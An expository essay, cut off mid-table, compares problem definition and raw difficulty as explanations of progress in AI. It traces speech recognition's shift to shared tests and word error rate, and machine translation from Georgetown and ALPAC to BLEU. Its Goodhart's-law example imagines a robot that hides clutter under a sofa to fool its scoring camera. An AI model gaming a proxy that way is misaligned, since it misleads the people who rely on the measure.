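# Problem definition and raw difficulty as predictors of progress in AI subfields

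## What the two explanations claim and how history can test them

Subfields of artificial intelligence (AI) such as speech recognition, machine translation, game playing and robotics have progressed at very different speeds. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Nearly three decades later, a robot that could tidy a living room was still news when the robot maker Figure announced one in *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* in March 2026. Folowosele (2026) noted in *Figure showcases Helix 02 powered humanoid robot cleaning a living room autonomously* that the company did not claim the robot was ready to ship. By May, Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* showed two of the robots tidying a bedroom together in two minutes.

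Gaps like this have two common explanations. The first is that chess is better defined. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so researchers always knew what they were aiming for and whether a change to a program had helped, while nobody has written down exactly what counts as a tidy room. The second is that tidying a room is harder. It takes more perception, data and physical skill than chess, so it would have come later however well anyone had specified it. Comparing chess with tidying cannot show which explanation is right, because the tasks differ in both definition and difficulty.

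The two explanations make different predictions about other cases. If progress depends on definition, a stalled field should speed up soon after its researchers agree on a goal and an easy way to score attempts, even though the task is no easier. Problems with equally good tests should advance at broadly similar rates, and a vague problem should stay stuck even if solving it would take little. The AI researcher Jason Wei has proposed a strong version of this view, the "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task's result is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. If progress depends instead on raw difficulty, meaning how much search, data, computation or insight a problem needs, a new test should change little by itself. Equally well-defined problems should be solved roughly in order of difficulty, and progress should follow the arrival of faster machines and larger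 data sets. Few people hold either view in its pure form, so it is more useful to ask how much of the record each accounts for, and whether a good definition helps only once a problem is within reach.

### What makes a problem well-defined

The term "well-defined" is as old as the field. John McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may reject a wrong one or run forever. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave the field its name, uses the same definition, with the requirement that the test be mechanical.

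McCarthy put the idea in terms of Turing machines, the idealised computers of mathematical logic. Here f_m(n) is the output of the m-th Turing machine when its input is the number n. The machine is the test, and a particular output r means success. Solving the problem means finding an input n for which f_m(n) = r, which is called inverting the function.

A procedure that solves every solvable problem of this kind is easy to write down. It tries the numbers in order. Because some of the computations never end, it gives each a limited number of steps, then returns to it later with a higher limit. If no solution exists, the procedure never stops. McCarthy knew it was impractical, and compared it to looking for a proof by "checking in some order all possible English essays". In his 1982 *Commentary on "The inversion"*, he recalled that he had written the paper in 1952 to clarify what "problem"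 means, and that the approach had not seemed promising even then.

Marvin Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, adopted the definition and wrote that all well-defined problems are in one sense trivial, since a blind search through every possibility will find a solution if there is one. In practice the search takes far too long. He estimated that a full search involves about 10⁴⁰ move choices for checkers and about 10¹²⁰ for chess, and that a parallel computer made of all the particles in the galaxy could not finish the chess search in any feasible time. A good definition lets people recognise a solution but does not make one feasible to find, and the people who introduced the term never assumed that it did.

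They also saw that some tests guide a search better than others. McCarthy complained that pure enumeration has no notion of partial success, even though knowing that one is close helps a search greatly. Minsky imagined a device that picks the better of any two attempts. If its choices are consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), the device defines progress, though not a goal. Even then, the searcher needs some idea of which untried attempts resemble the good ones. If small changes to an attempt produce small changes in its score, a program can improve its answers step by step. But Minsky observed that on many hard problems a small change either does nothing or changes the result drastically, so this method fails. A pass-or-fail test can therefore make a problem well-defined while giving researchers very little guidance on how to solve it.

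Minsky did not say what an ill-defined problem was. Walter Reitman, who taught psychology at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, took up the question by studying a composer at work. Bell (2020), in *On fugues and functionalism*, describes how Reitman and the pianist Marta Sánchez recorded the composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue, a piece built on the imitation of one theme. The composer started with a single requirement, that the result be a fugue, and discovered others as he worked. He rejected one counter-melody because it repeated the theme, a fault that nobody could have listed before the theme existed.

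Reitman's 1964 paper turned this into a classification. As Goel (1992) summarises it in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, Reitman sorted problems by how information is distributed across their parts. A puzzle specifies the starting point, the goal and the permitted steps, while the brief for a novel or a bridge gives part of the starting point, less of the goal, and nothing about the steps. Goel then compared recordings of three designers at work with recordings of two students solving an arithmetic puzzle in which letters stand for digits. The puzzle had a built-in stopping rule, whereas the designers decided when to stop based on their own taste, professional standards and the client's expectations. At times they also tried to change the brief to suit what they already knew how to do. Five recordings are a small sample, but the difference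 in stopping rules is hard to dispute. It matters for a research field because two groups that stop by different rules cannot tell which of them is ahead.

Goel's recordings also suggest that being ill-defined is different from being hard. An architect who split a post office into 34 parts made only 7.4% of the possible connections between them. A puzzle solver with just six columns made 20%, because a carried digit cannot be ignored in arithmetic, while the architect had far more freedom to leave things out.

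Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, doubted that there was any real boundary. He listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing solutions and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. It can represent the possible moves.
4. It can represent whatever it may learn about the problem.
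5. If it acts on the outside world, its picture of how that world responds is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

A robot's task in a real room fails the fifth condition. Simon argued that chess also fails to meet all six, although it appears to meet them. The best move is exactly defined in principle, but no machine can search far enough to find it. A program instead chooses the move with the highest approximate evaluation, which may still lose the game. After the opponent replies, perhaps unexpectedly, the program has a new problem. Simon concluded that chess is well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game. He thought that problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver.

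This describes chess programs well, but it makes the two explanations hard to compare. Simon's sixth condition depends on the power of the solver, so chess counts as ill structured partly because it is hard, and a faster computer would make it better structured. *Concepts, structures, and goals* (Lynch, Ashley, Pinkwart and colleagues, 2009) mixes the two in a similar way by including intractable concepts and criteria among the marks of an ill-defined problem. If difficulty is part of the definition of "ill-defined", historical evidence cannot separate the two explanations. McCarthy and Minsky's narrower sense avoids this: a problem is well-defined if it has an agreed goal and a test that settles whether a proposed solution meets it, and the amount of search counts as difficulty. In that sense chess is about as well-defined as a problem can be, because players agree on what counts as checkmate.

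### The three parts of definition

Simon's distinction between winning the game and maximising an evaluation is still worth keeping, because most fields have no checkmate and work with a stand-in. When people describe a field's problem as clear, they may have any of three things in mind:

1. Agreement on the goal. Would researchers in the field accept the same result as success?
2. A cheap test. How quickly, cheaply and reliably can someone check a proposed solution? Anyone can read off the result of a chess game, while the faults of a new house may take its owners years to find.
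3. Proxy validity. Most tests score a proxy measure, a quantity that is easy to score and stands in for the thing people want. How closely does it track that thing, and does it go on doing so once people optimise it?

People can agree on a goal even when a problem has more than one right answer. *Considering ill-definedness of problem tasks under the aspect of solution space* describes a five-step scale that runs from problems with one solution to problems whose solutions nobody can verify. Problems on the fourth step allow a great variety of strategies, but people can still check the results. For a research field, the difference between the fourth and fifth steps probably matters most.

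Proxy validity is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a proxy often looks fine until people start to rely on it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. For example, a developer might score a tidying robot by how few loose objects a ceiling camera can see. The score is a reasonable measure of tidiness for a clumsy robot, but a robot trained hard enough on it may learn to push everything under the sofa, where the camera can't see it.

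### Judging difficulty without hindsight

A problem's difficulty is harder to judge than how well defined it is. The obvious evidence that a problem is hard is that it took a long time to solve, but it is circular to then use its difficulty to explain the delay. The comparison needs signs of difficulty that someone could assess without knowing when the problem was solved. There are at least four, and all have flaws.

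The size of the search space is the most objective measure of raw difficulty. By Minsky's figures, the space for chess is about 10⁸⁰ times larger than the space for checkers, and one can calculate such figures before anyone has solved either game. But size can overstate the difficulty when a program can improve its answer step by step. Minsky noted that the work of finding the right direction then grows only in proportion to the number of quantities the program has to adjust. Size can also understate the difficulty of a small puzzle. *Human Problem Solving* (Young, 2022), a summary of Allen Newell and Simon's book of the same name, gives the example of the nine-dot puzzle, in which one must cross nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pencil. The hard part is finding the space that contains the solution, since most people never think of letting a line run past the edge of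 the square. For tidying a room, there is no natural way to count the possibilities.

The data and computation that a solution used also come in numbers, though only after the fact, and they measure the first method that worked and not the least that the problem requires. Human effort, counted in researchers and years, has a different drawback. People flock to problems on which they can see themselves making headway, so a clear test may itself raise the effort. (How easy people find a task is no substitute, since much that comes easily to people is hard for machines, an observation that goes by the name of Moravec's paradox.)

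Expert forecasts made beforehand are free of hindsight. But they record only what informed people believed, and a forecaster may expect slow progress either because the task is hard or because there is no test for it. None of these signs would be strong evidence alone, but where several agree, it seems fair to call one problem harder than another.

### Progress on a benchmark and progress on the problem

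Progress also needs a careful definition, because one kind of progress does not guarantee another. Scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare systems, can rise without any progress on the original problem. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, separates benchmark progress (a better score on fixed data) from method progress (a better technique under stated conditions) and problem progress (a better understanding of, or solution to, what people originally wanted).

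An example comes from his own field, super-resolution, in which systems add detail to coarse images. Many benchmarks use coarse images made by shrinking sharp ones on a computer. A system can become excellent at undoing that shrinking and still do poorly on pictures from real cameras, which lose detail in other ways. This proxy was inaccurate before anyone optimised it, and optimisation can then widen the gap between the proxy and the real goal.

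Apparent progress on a problem can also come without a score. In January 2026 Figure showed its robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher without human help, performing 61 actions in a row over four minutes. But the company gave no error rates or number of attempts, as The Decoder pointed out in *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, so outsiders could not tell how often the robot succeeds or whether a competitor's would do better.

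This biases the historical record. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that large-scale experiments and benchmark results often drive modern AI more than explanatory theory does. Fields with benchmarks therefore leave curves of scores over time, while a field without them may leave only videos. Anyone who judges by the curves will tend to conclude that benchmarks cause progress, partly because benchmarks make progress visible. So the histories need evidence other than scores, such as whether people came to rely on the systems in ordinary use.

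### Two comparisons

Two comparisons provide most of the evidence. The first follows a single problem across a change in its definition. Speech recognition is the natural candidate because the field adopted the common task method, in which all groups work on shared data and one public measure scores them on withheld test data. Turning speech into text was just as hard after that change, so a jump in the pace of work would support problem definition as the explanation.

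A change of pace after a field adopts a shared test would not prove that the test caused it. Computers were getting faster over the same years, and new tests often come with new funding. A field may also adopt a shared test only once its methods work well enough to get a respectable score. The evidence is stronger if the change follows soon after the test, and stronger still if a neighbouring field had the same computers but no test and no such change.

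The other comparison holds definition fixed and lets difficulty vary. Board games suit it well because each has exact rules and an undisputed result. If machines mastered some games decades before others, the quality of the definition cannot be the reason, but effort could be, since researchers may have cared more about some games than others.

A few histories cannot settle statistically which explanation is better. Only a few subfields have a long enough record, there are at least two causes with several components each, and anyone who picks the cases today already knows how they turned out. The cases are also not independent, since neural networks transformed speech recognition, translation and game playing within a few years of one another. But single cases can rule out strong claims. A perfectly well-defined problem that saw little progress despite decades of serious work shows that a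 clear definition is not sufficient, and a vague problem that advanced quickly shows that one is not always necessary.

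## Speech recognition before and after a shared test

Speech recognition has kept much the same goal throughout its history. Zue, Cole and Ward's *Speech Recognition* defines the task as converting an acoustic signal into a set of words. That definition also fits the machines that Bell Laboratories built in the 1950s to recognise single spoken digits. In the mid-1980s, however, the field changed how it tested its systems.

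### Pierce's letter

In 1969 John Pierce attacked the field in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Pierce was a senior research manager at Bell Labs and had chaired the committee behind the ALPAC report on machine translation. He described how researchers raised money: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor."

*Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese article that borrows Pierce's title, summarises his case. Pierce argued that the problem was difficult because people hear little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, for example, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. A general-purpose recogniser would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce also criticised the field's methods, writing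 that years of spending had produced no basic, clear and certain knowledge because researchers were collecting experiences instead of running experiments.

The second complaint was hard to answer. One AI researcher who drafted a rebuttal conceded that results in the field were often obscure, and that computer scientists had not yet worked out what made a good experiment. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research and did not resume it until some years later, when Fumitada Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

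### A target without an agreed test

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), started a programme called Speech Understanding Research. As the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts, Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, among them Allen Newell, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. He committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue for five more.

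The advisers put their targets in writing. Raj Reddy, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the main ones in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. The system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers. It had to get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10% of sentences and run in a few times real time on a computer that could execute 100 million instructions a second. Reddy's group built a series of systems and threw most of them away.

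One of these systems, Harpy, met the targets in September 1976. Its designers had compiled every sentence it would accept, with the possible pronunciations, into one large network. Harpy worked through a recording from left to right, looking for the path through the network that best matched the sound. To limit the number of candidates, it used a method called beam search, keeping only the paths that scored close to the best one at each step. On a document-retrieval task with 1,011 words, Harpy got 3% of words wrong and misinterpreted 5% of sentences. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary report, gives 91% sentence accuracy for five speakers. That is compatible with the 5% figure if the committee counted a sentence as wrong when any word was wrong, since a system can get "the" wrong and still retrieve the right document.

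Harpy also needed only about a tenth of the computation the targets allowed. Even so, DARPA told a congressional committee in its statement for fiscal year 1978 that the best system took twenty times as long as the speech it processed. These figures imply a machine that ran perhaps 1.5 million instructions a second, far slower than the one the advisers had assumed.

The programme's weakness was its test. According to the National Research Council, nobody had settled the details of testing at the outset, and the way the agency handled the final tests caused a dispute. One system, built jointly by SRI and the System Development Corporation, was never tested. The HWIM system from the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman correctly understood about half of its test sentences, but it allowed a more general range of sentences than Harpy did. The range of sentences a system allows can greatly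 affect its accuracy. Reddy reports that Hearsay-II, Harpy's sister system, got 16% of sentences wrong with a simple grammar and 42% wrong with a more complex one, using the same 1,000-odd words. Because the target fixed the size of the vocabulary but let each group choose its own task, the results could not show which group was ahead, or by how much.

### Why the money stopped

Accounts of how the programme ended differ. Mark Liberman, a linguist who worked at Bell Labs and later founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes recordings to researchers, has dated it to 1972–75 in talks. He says the agency considered it a failure and ended its funding after three years. Reddy, who had a clear stake in how the programme was judged, called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget.

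Records from the time indicate that DARPA's speech programme ran for its full five-year term; the agency cancelled the second five years. Harpy was demonstrated in the autumn of 1976, and DARPA then listed the research as complete and the programme as terminated. Being on that list did not imply failure, since it also includes an X-ray laser that the agency described as technically very successful.

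J.C.R. Licklider, who had advised on the programme and had once run the same office, later said the programme met its main objectives but never produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Some of the agency's managers believed it had missed its goals, partly because of the dispute over testing. By 1975 the agency's new director, George Heilmeier, was also pressing university AI groups to work on problems with a direct military use. So Reddy is right that the system met its targets, but Liberman is also right that influential people, including some at the agency paying for the work, saw a failure.

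Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, blames the funding drought that followed on Pierce's criticisms. They explain the drought at Bell Labs well, but can only partly explain the one in Washington, since Roberts started the programme two years after the letter and over the objections of Pierce's committee. Pierce probably made a second round of funding harder to defend once the results were in doubt.

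The programme is an awkward mixed case for the comparison between problem definition and difficulty. It had an agreed goal with numerical targets, which most AI projects of the time lacked. But it had no test that was easy to run and accepted by everybody, and it lost its funding as a result.

### The common task method

Large-scale funding came back in 1984 as part of DARPA's Strategic Computing Program. Over the next two years Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, and David Pallett, of the National Bureau of Standards (since 1988 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), built the arrangement that Liberman calls the common task method. The National Research Council attributes the care they took over scoring to the earlier dispute. A typical round went as follows:

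1. The funders and the researchers agree on a written evaluation plan, which specifies the task, the data and the scoring rule before anyone starts work.
2. NIST publishes the scoring software, so that any group can compute its own score exactly as the judges will.
3. Every group receives the same recordings and transcripts for training its system and for practice tests.
4. NIST holds back a further set of recordings. On a fixed date it releases the audio without the transcripts, and each group sends in what its system heard.
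5. NIST scores all the entries, and the groups meet to compare results and explain their methods.

The held-back recordings are essential because if a group tuned its system to quirks of the practice data, its score would drop on the real test, and its competitors and sponsor would see the drop.

Many people disliked the idea. According to Liberman, sceptics who agreed with Pierce thought that measurement could not make an impossible task possible, and researchers felt that the agency was treating them like schoolchildren. He gives three reasons why it worked anyway, the simplest being that funders could see progress. They no longer had to judge a demonstration, and a programme whose error rate fell every year was easy to defend.

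His second reason is that researchers could test themselves. People who had resented official tests twice a year were soon running the scoring software every hour. This addressed a problem Reddy had described in the 1970s. The designer of a speech system faced 10 to 15 major decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which by his estimate left between a million and a hundred million possible designs. The choices interacted, so nobody could judge one outside a complete system. Reddy attributed the field's slow progress directly to this. With an automatic score, a researcher can see within the hour whether the latest change helped, although the number of possible designs stays the same. The score works much like the device Minsky imagined for picking the better of two attempts.

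The third reason is that a shared culture formed. Groups that used the same data and measure could understand and copy one another's work, and taking part became valuable enough that laboratories joined without DARPA money. The National Research Council names AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI among the participants that were not government contractors, and reports that every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques.

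### How the word error rate works

The measure itself is simple. A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one so as to minimise the number of differences, and then counts them:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words spoken. Suppose a person says "please move the meeting to four on Friday", which has eight words, and the system writes "please move meeting to for on a Friday". The system has deleted "the", substituted "for" for "four" and inserted "a". The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 8, or 37.5%. Because insertions count, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

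The word error rate's main weakness as a proxy is that it gives every word the same weight. If a doctor dictates "the patient has no history of heart disease" and the system drops "no", the word error rate is 12.5%, the same as for dropping "the". At the time of Harpy, the programme scored meaning, which is closer to what users want but requires a decision about what each sentence means. The word error rate is less valid in that respect, but a computer can calculate it in seconds and the result is hard to dispute.

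Liberman observed that, under the common task method, the error rate on a task tends to fall by a roughly fixed percentage each year until it nears a floor that depends on the task and data quality. Large reductions can still take many years. If the error rate starts at 40% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, it is 40 × 0.9ᵗ percent after t years. It reaches 5% when 0.9ᵗ = 1/8, which gives t = ln 8 / −ln 0.9 ≈ 19.7 years.

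The first year of that decline removes four percentage points, and the twentieth only about half a point. On a test of 10,000 words, the twentieth year's improvement amounts to about 54 fewer mistakes. No audience at a demonstration would notice it, and two laboratories using different recordings could not distinguish it from chance. When improvements are this small, researchers need a common test to know they are making progress, which may be why the period before 1985 seems so unproductive in hindsight.

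### The same measure on harder speech

NIST kept word error rate as its measure while it moved on to new kinds of speech. Many of the same groups took part, using the same generation of computers, so differences between the error-rate curves mostly reflect the kind of speech being tested.

The early tests used recordings of people reading sentences aloud into a good microphone. By the mid-1990s, the best systems had an error rate of about 7% on large-vocabulary newspaper text read aloud. On broadcast news, which mixes trained announcers with interviews, music and telephone reports, error rates fell from about 30% in 1996 to around 10% in 2003, and then levelled off.

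Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls, recorded around 1990, in which strangers chat about an assigned topic. People on the phone mumble, restart their sentences and talk over each other. Systems got roughly half the words wrong in the mid-1990s and still missed about 15% on this type of speech in 2004. They did even worse on meetings. Error rates stayed around 25% to 30% for much of the 2000s when each participant wore a headset, and were 40% or more when the microphones stood on the table. The tabletop rates barely changed before NIST's series of tests ended in 2009.

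The curves line up in the order anyone would have guessed beforehand from the noise, the distance to the microphone and the number of people talking. If a good test were enough for progress, they should have looked alike, because all the tasks had the same one. This is good evidence that raw difficulty predicts progress, although the curve for read speech stopped partly because the organisers lost interest in it. Huang, Baker and Reddy point out in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that progress on one task led the community to harder ones.

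Switchboard's later history also shows the limits of a test. After years of small gains, Microsoft researchers reported in 2011 that replacing part of a standard recogniser with a deep neural network cut the error rate on conversational telephone speech from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both figures are higher than NIST's best because the system was simpler than those in the competition. At 10% a year, a cut that size would have taken nearly four years. The goal, the measure and the training recordings were all old, but the method for training large networks and the processors fast enough to run it were new.

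### Human parity on Switchboard

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recognition system had reached human parity. On the Switchboard part of a NIST test from 2000, the system had an error rate of 5.8%, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. On the harder part, calls between friends and family, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%. In March 2017 IBM reported 5.5% for its own system on Switchboard, but the more careful transcribers it had hired had an error rate of only 5.1%, and IBM concluded that parity was still some way off. On the calls between friends and family, IBM measured 10.3% for its system and 6.8% for people. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% on Switchboard in August 2017.

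The human score moved by almost a percentage point because different people did the transcribing, so "parity" depended on how carefully the humans worked. IBM's researchers also noted that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test set appeared in the training data. The parity claims were true of the stated test but told people little about how well the systems would recognise unfamiliar speakers in a noisy room. Baker, Deng, Glass and colleagues had already warned in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (2009) that recognisers often got much worse on audio that differed even slightly from their training data.

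Liberman encountered the same gap two years after the parity claims. In a post that the blog New Savanna reprinted as *Mark Liberman on speech recognition 26 Nov 2019* (2019), he described a talk he gave at a workshop on tracking Alzheimer's disease with a phone app. He was hopeful about the idea but told the audience that speech recognition was not yet good enough to score patients' spoken answers reliably.

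Recent systems make far fewer errors, but the order of difficulty is the same. In July 2025 the chip maker NVIDIA reported error rates for its Canary-Qwen model of 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks and about 10% on recordings of meetings. Speech is still hardest to recognize when microphones are distant and voices overlap. In a 2024 competition on real office meetings, a team from the University of Science and Technology of China reported error rates on development recordings of about 14% with several microphones and 23% with one. The competition also counted a word as wrong if the system credited it to the wrong speaker, so these rates are not directly comparable with the older ones. They are still well above the rates claimed for Switchboard, and office meetings are much closer to ordinary life.

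### Would it have happened without the test?

The main objection to crediting the common task method is that the winning ideas predate it. Hidden Markov models treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states. They learn from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. Mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses had developed the theory by the late 1960s. James Baker demonstrated Dragon, a recogniser based on these models, at Carnegie Mellon in April 1974. It got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, compared with 69% for the group's earlier system, but was 5 to 10 times slower.

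IBM went further. From 1972, Frederick Jelinek's group there treated recognition as a statistical problem and used large amounts of text to estimate how likely one word is to follow others. James Baker and his wife Janet joined IBM in 1975. By the mid-1980s, IBM's Tangora system could take dictation with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, as long as the speaker paused between them. IBM did all this without a public test, including during the years when DARPA was funding little speech research.

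This rules out the claim that a shared test is necessary for invention. It is weaker evidence against the view that some test is necessary, because Jelinek's group scored its systems by their error rate on its own recordings. A single rich laboratory therefore had a clear goal and an easy way to measure progress long before the field did, but it had no way to convince everybody else. Huang and colleagues recall that linguists and AI experts doubted such a simple model could represent language. The approach was public from 1974 but became standard across the field only in the late 1980s, once people could see that groups using it did better. This delay of more than ten years is the best evidence that the shared test sped up progress, though it is more about how ideas spread than how people found them.

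Computing power is the other half of the objection, and it was decisive for products. According to the National Research Council, a program that the Bakers developed at IBM took about an hour to decode one spoken sentence. If the sentence lasted four seconds, the program was 900 times too slow. Baker and colleagues estimated that the computation available at a given cost doubled every 12 to 18 months, so the same program would have needed 10 to 15 years to reach real time without any improvements. The history of the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, roughly fits this estimate. Dragon showed a 5,000-word continuous recogniser on a personal computer in 1990, and began work on a general dictation product in late 1993, when its founders saw that desktop machines would soon be fast enough. The product went on sale in 1997, and by the end of that year Dragon and IBM had together sold more than 75,000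 copies of their dictation software. Reddy had predicted in 1976 that a $20,000 system for connected speech was possible within ten years, but it took longer than that and cost less.

Faster computers do not fully explain the progress, since computers also got faster between 1976 and 1985, when most of the field outside IBM had little to show. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody scored systems from those years on a common scale. The new tests also came with new funding and large shared collections of recorded speech. Baker and colleagues wrote that the simplest and best way to improve a recogniser was to train it on more data for its task. Research groups might have gained much of the benefit from the recordings alone, without a NIST competition, but it is unclear who would have paid for the recordings without an agreed task.

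The National Research Council noted that the shared test may also have narrowed the range of approaches. In 1996, *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, by Hervé Bourlard and colleagues, argued that a promising new method usually starts out worse than a mature one, so a field that rejects every increase in error will abandon it too early. Hidden Markov models still dominated in 2009, more than thirty years after their introduction, although some researchers had been trying neural networks for speech since the 1980s. The networks that succeeded in 2011 relied on computing power that nobody had in 1990, so the annual competitions may not have delayed them much.

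## Machine translation and imperfect measures

A sentence can have many correct translations, whereas a speech recording has one correct transcript. The French phrase "il pleut des cordes" can become "it's pouring" or "it's raining cats and dogs", and in a weather report "heavy rain" would be better than either. These choices multiply, so a sentence with ten places where two wordings are equally good has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, good translations. Markus Dreyer and Daniel Marcu had annotators write down the acceptable alternatives for each part of a sentence, and concluded in *HyTER* (2012) that ordinary sentences have billions of correct translations.

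People who read both languages can often tell that one translation is better than another, but nobody has written a rule that accepts all the good ones and rejects the rest. Translation is therefore not well-defined in McCarthy's sense. Machine translation made little progress for decades, then improved rapidly without anyone having found such a rule, so a field can advance without a proper test of success.

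### From Georgetown to ALPAC

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York an IBM 701 computer translating Russian sentences into English. *Language Translation by Machine* (Macdonald, 1954) reported it as the first successful demonstration of its kind. The program had 250 words and six grammar rules, and its designers had chosen sentences to suit those limits. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) recounts that the demonstration still raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought such translation might take five years, or perhaps three.

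The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first full-time researcher in machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel saw no way for a program to work this out without a universal encyclopedia, and he thought the idea of building one was absurd.

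Bar-Hillel's argument is about raw difficulty. Everyone agrees on what "pen" means in the story, but working it out requires knowledge that is hard to give a machine. He was right about that need and about the machines of 1960, but he did not foresee that programs could learn much of the knowledge from text, as language models now do in pretraining, without anyone compiling an encyclopedia.

By 1964 the government agencies paying for the research had grown impatient and asked for a review. Pierce's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) took more measurements than the field had. The psychologist John Carroll had raters score human and machine translations of Russian scientific prose, sentence by sentence, for how easy they were to understand and how much of the original they had lost. The human translations did clearly better. In reading tests the committee reviewed, people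 read unedited machine output more slowly and understood less of it. The committee also looked at prices and at the supply of translators, which it found ample. It concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive, with "no immediate or predictable prospect" of becoming useful. ALPAC (1966) recommended that the government pay for better human translation, with machine aids where they helped, and for basic research in computational linguistics.

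American funding for machine translation fell steeply, though less suddenly and less completely than in the usual story, in which the ALPAC report ended it. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says that the report stopped substantial funding for some twenty years, and that interest in the subject was almost shameful for years afterwards. His general history, *Machine Translation*, says that the report ended most funding for a decade. The government had spent about $20 million on the field by the time of the review, and DARPA did not start another large translation programme until the early 1990s. But the decline had begun before the report, since Georgetown lost its main grant in 1963, and some funding continued after it. The Air Force kept translating Russian by machine, replaced its old system with Systran in 1970, and supported research at the University of Texas into the 1970s.

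ALPAC's tests were a sound way to judge the systems of the day, but they were useless as a research tool. Each test needed a panel of people, so researchers could not repeat Carroll's experiment every time they changed a grammar rule.

### Translation as a problem of probability

In the late 1980s, members of IBM's speech group applied the statistical methods they had used for dictation to translation. Peter Brown and colleagues described the idea in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). Given a French sentence F, the system looks for the English sentence E that is most probable. By Bayes' rule,

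P(E | F) = P(E) × P(F | E) / P(F)

P(F) is the same for every candidate English sentence, so the system only has to find the E that makes P(E) × P(F | E) largest. The first factor measures how likely E is as English, and the system can estimate it from English text alone. The second measures how well E accounts for the French. To estimate it, the group needed parallel text, meaning the same material in both languages, which they found in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament.

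Parallel text shows which sentences correspond but not which words do. Brown and colleagues solved this in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993) with five models, the simplest of which ignores word order. Suppose the program has no dictionary, only two pairs of text, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower". It starts by giving each of the three French words a probability of 1/3 of translating "the". It then divides each French word equally between the two English words it appears with. "The" gets two halves of "la", half of "maison" and half of "fleur", so the estimate for "la" rises to 1/2. In the second round, "house" gets a larger share of "maison" than "the" does, which raises the estimate for "la" to 3/5. Further rounds move it towards 1.

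The researchers aimed to make the sentences that human translators had written as probable as possible. A computer could score this goal, and they could pursue it without defining a correct translation. But the score did not measure whether the output was any good, so they still had to read it. In the 1990 paper, the group tried a small version of the system on 73 new sentences and judged 35 of the results acceptable, only four of which matched the official translation word for word.

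When DARPA tested the full system in the early 1990s, human judges found its English more fluent than Systran's but less faithful to the French. Those tests again required panels of people and months of work.

### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM offered a substitute in *BLEU* (2002). The letters stand for "bilingual evaluation understudy", because they meant it to fill in for human judges when a quick answer was needed. BLEU compares the output with one or more human translations, called references, and counts the short word sequences they share. The formula is

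BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in a reference. The count is clipped, so a sequence earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, a program could output "the the the" and get a perfect single-word score. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of a program that outputs only the few words it is sure of. BP is 1 when the output's word count, c, is larger than the reference's word count, r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

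Suppose the reference is "the committee will meet again on Friday to vote on the budget", and a system writes "the committee will meet on the Friday for the vote". The output has "the" three times and the reference has it twice, so one "the" earns nothing. "For" does not occur in the reference at all. That leaves 8 matches out of 10 single words, and longer sequences match less often:

| Words in sequence | Sequences in the output | Matches after clipping | Precision |
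|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
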